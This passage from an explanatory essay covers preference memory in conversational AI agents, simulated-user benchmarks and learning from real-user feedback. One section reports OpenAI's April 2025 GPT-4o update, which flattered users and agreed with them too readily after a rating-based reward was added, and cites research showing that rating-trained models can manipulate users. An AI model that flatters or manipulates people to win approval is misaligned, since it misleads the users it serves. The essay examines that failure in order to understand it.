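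The benchmark probably exaggerates how much memory improves the final answer, because its simulated users learn nothing from a correct explanation in the wrong style. Real people often would, as Mehri and colleagues acknowledge. *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents* (Hao, Mehri and colleagues, 2026) later used a version with 60 sessions per user and an average of 43 preferences. An agent without memory succeeded in 54.3% of sessions. The best memory system raised this only to 55.2%, though it reduced the amount users had to write by 17%. Giving the agent every stored preference at once lowered success to 50.9%, so an assistant also has to choose which memories to use.

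Mehri and colleagues also had 19 people complete three sessions with an agent that had memory and three with one that did not. In the third session, the median conversation about coding took 6 turns with memory and 10 without. When the tasks varied between writing, mathematics and coding, the medians were 4 and 8. But on these varied tasks, the agent with memory already took fewer turns in the first session (6 compared with 8), before it had anything to remember, so memory can explain only part of the final difference. The participants also followed preferences assigned to them. They found that the agent applied the preferences it had learned less well than those they restated in the session.

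Preferences about style are also the easiest to carry over. Someone who likes short answers probably likes them in most conversations, but someone who paid extra for a direct flight to a business meeting may want the cheapest fare for a family holiday. An agent that relied on memory to book the holiday would make a confident mistake, which it could prevent by stating its assumption or asking a short question.

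### Learning from real users

Hao and colleagues' memory system learns from the user's next message. Words such as "incorrect" and "redo" count against the memories the agent has just used, and words such as "thanks" count in their favour. They tested this only with simulated users, but a deployed assistant could collect similar signals from millions of real ones. That would remove the gap between simulated and real users, though users' approval can still be a poor measure of how well the assistant served them.

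In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and agreed with them so readily that OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI explained that May that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Trials with a small share of users had looked positive. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test specifically for flattery and went ahead.

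OpenAI changed several things at once, so the case doesn't show how much harm the ratings alone did. But more realistic simulated users would not have solved the problem, because the ratings and the trials both came from real people. A rating given during a conversation records whether the user liked a reply, often before they could find out whether it was right. Williams and colleagues had already shown in simulation that training on such ratings can lead models to manipulate users. In its 2026 Model Spec, OpenAI warns against a model that "optimizes for immediate approval".

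People's actions, such as keeping a document, rewriting half of it or cancelling a booking a week later, may be more informative than their ratings. But these signals can also mislead. If a developer penalised an agent for every interruption, the agent would lose reward even when users stopped it because they already had enough help, and it would lose more with experienced users, who interrupt more. GRPO's comparisons also require repeating a conversation from the same starting point, which real users can't do.

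It isn't publicly known whether practice with simulated users produced any of the behaviour in Claude Code's records. Anthropic states that it trains Claude to ask clarifying questions when a task is ambiguous, but doesn't explain how. OpenAI is exploring new ways to teach its models the values in the Model Spec and plans to share the results. Neither company mentions elicitation environments in these statements. Researchers at Salesforce, Microsoft and Meta have published work on this kind of training, but their experiments used small open models.

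If a developer did disclose such training, its records could show whether the agent asked more questions afterwards and whether users interrupted it less. But the mix of users might also have changed. The number of people using Claude Code doubled between January and mid-February 2026, and newcomers interrupt less often than experienced users, so the interruption rate could fall even if the agent stayed the same.
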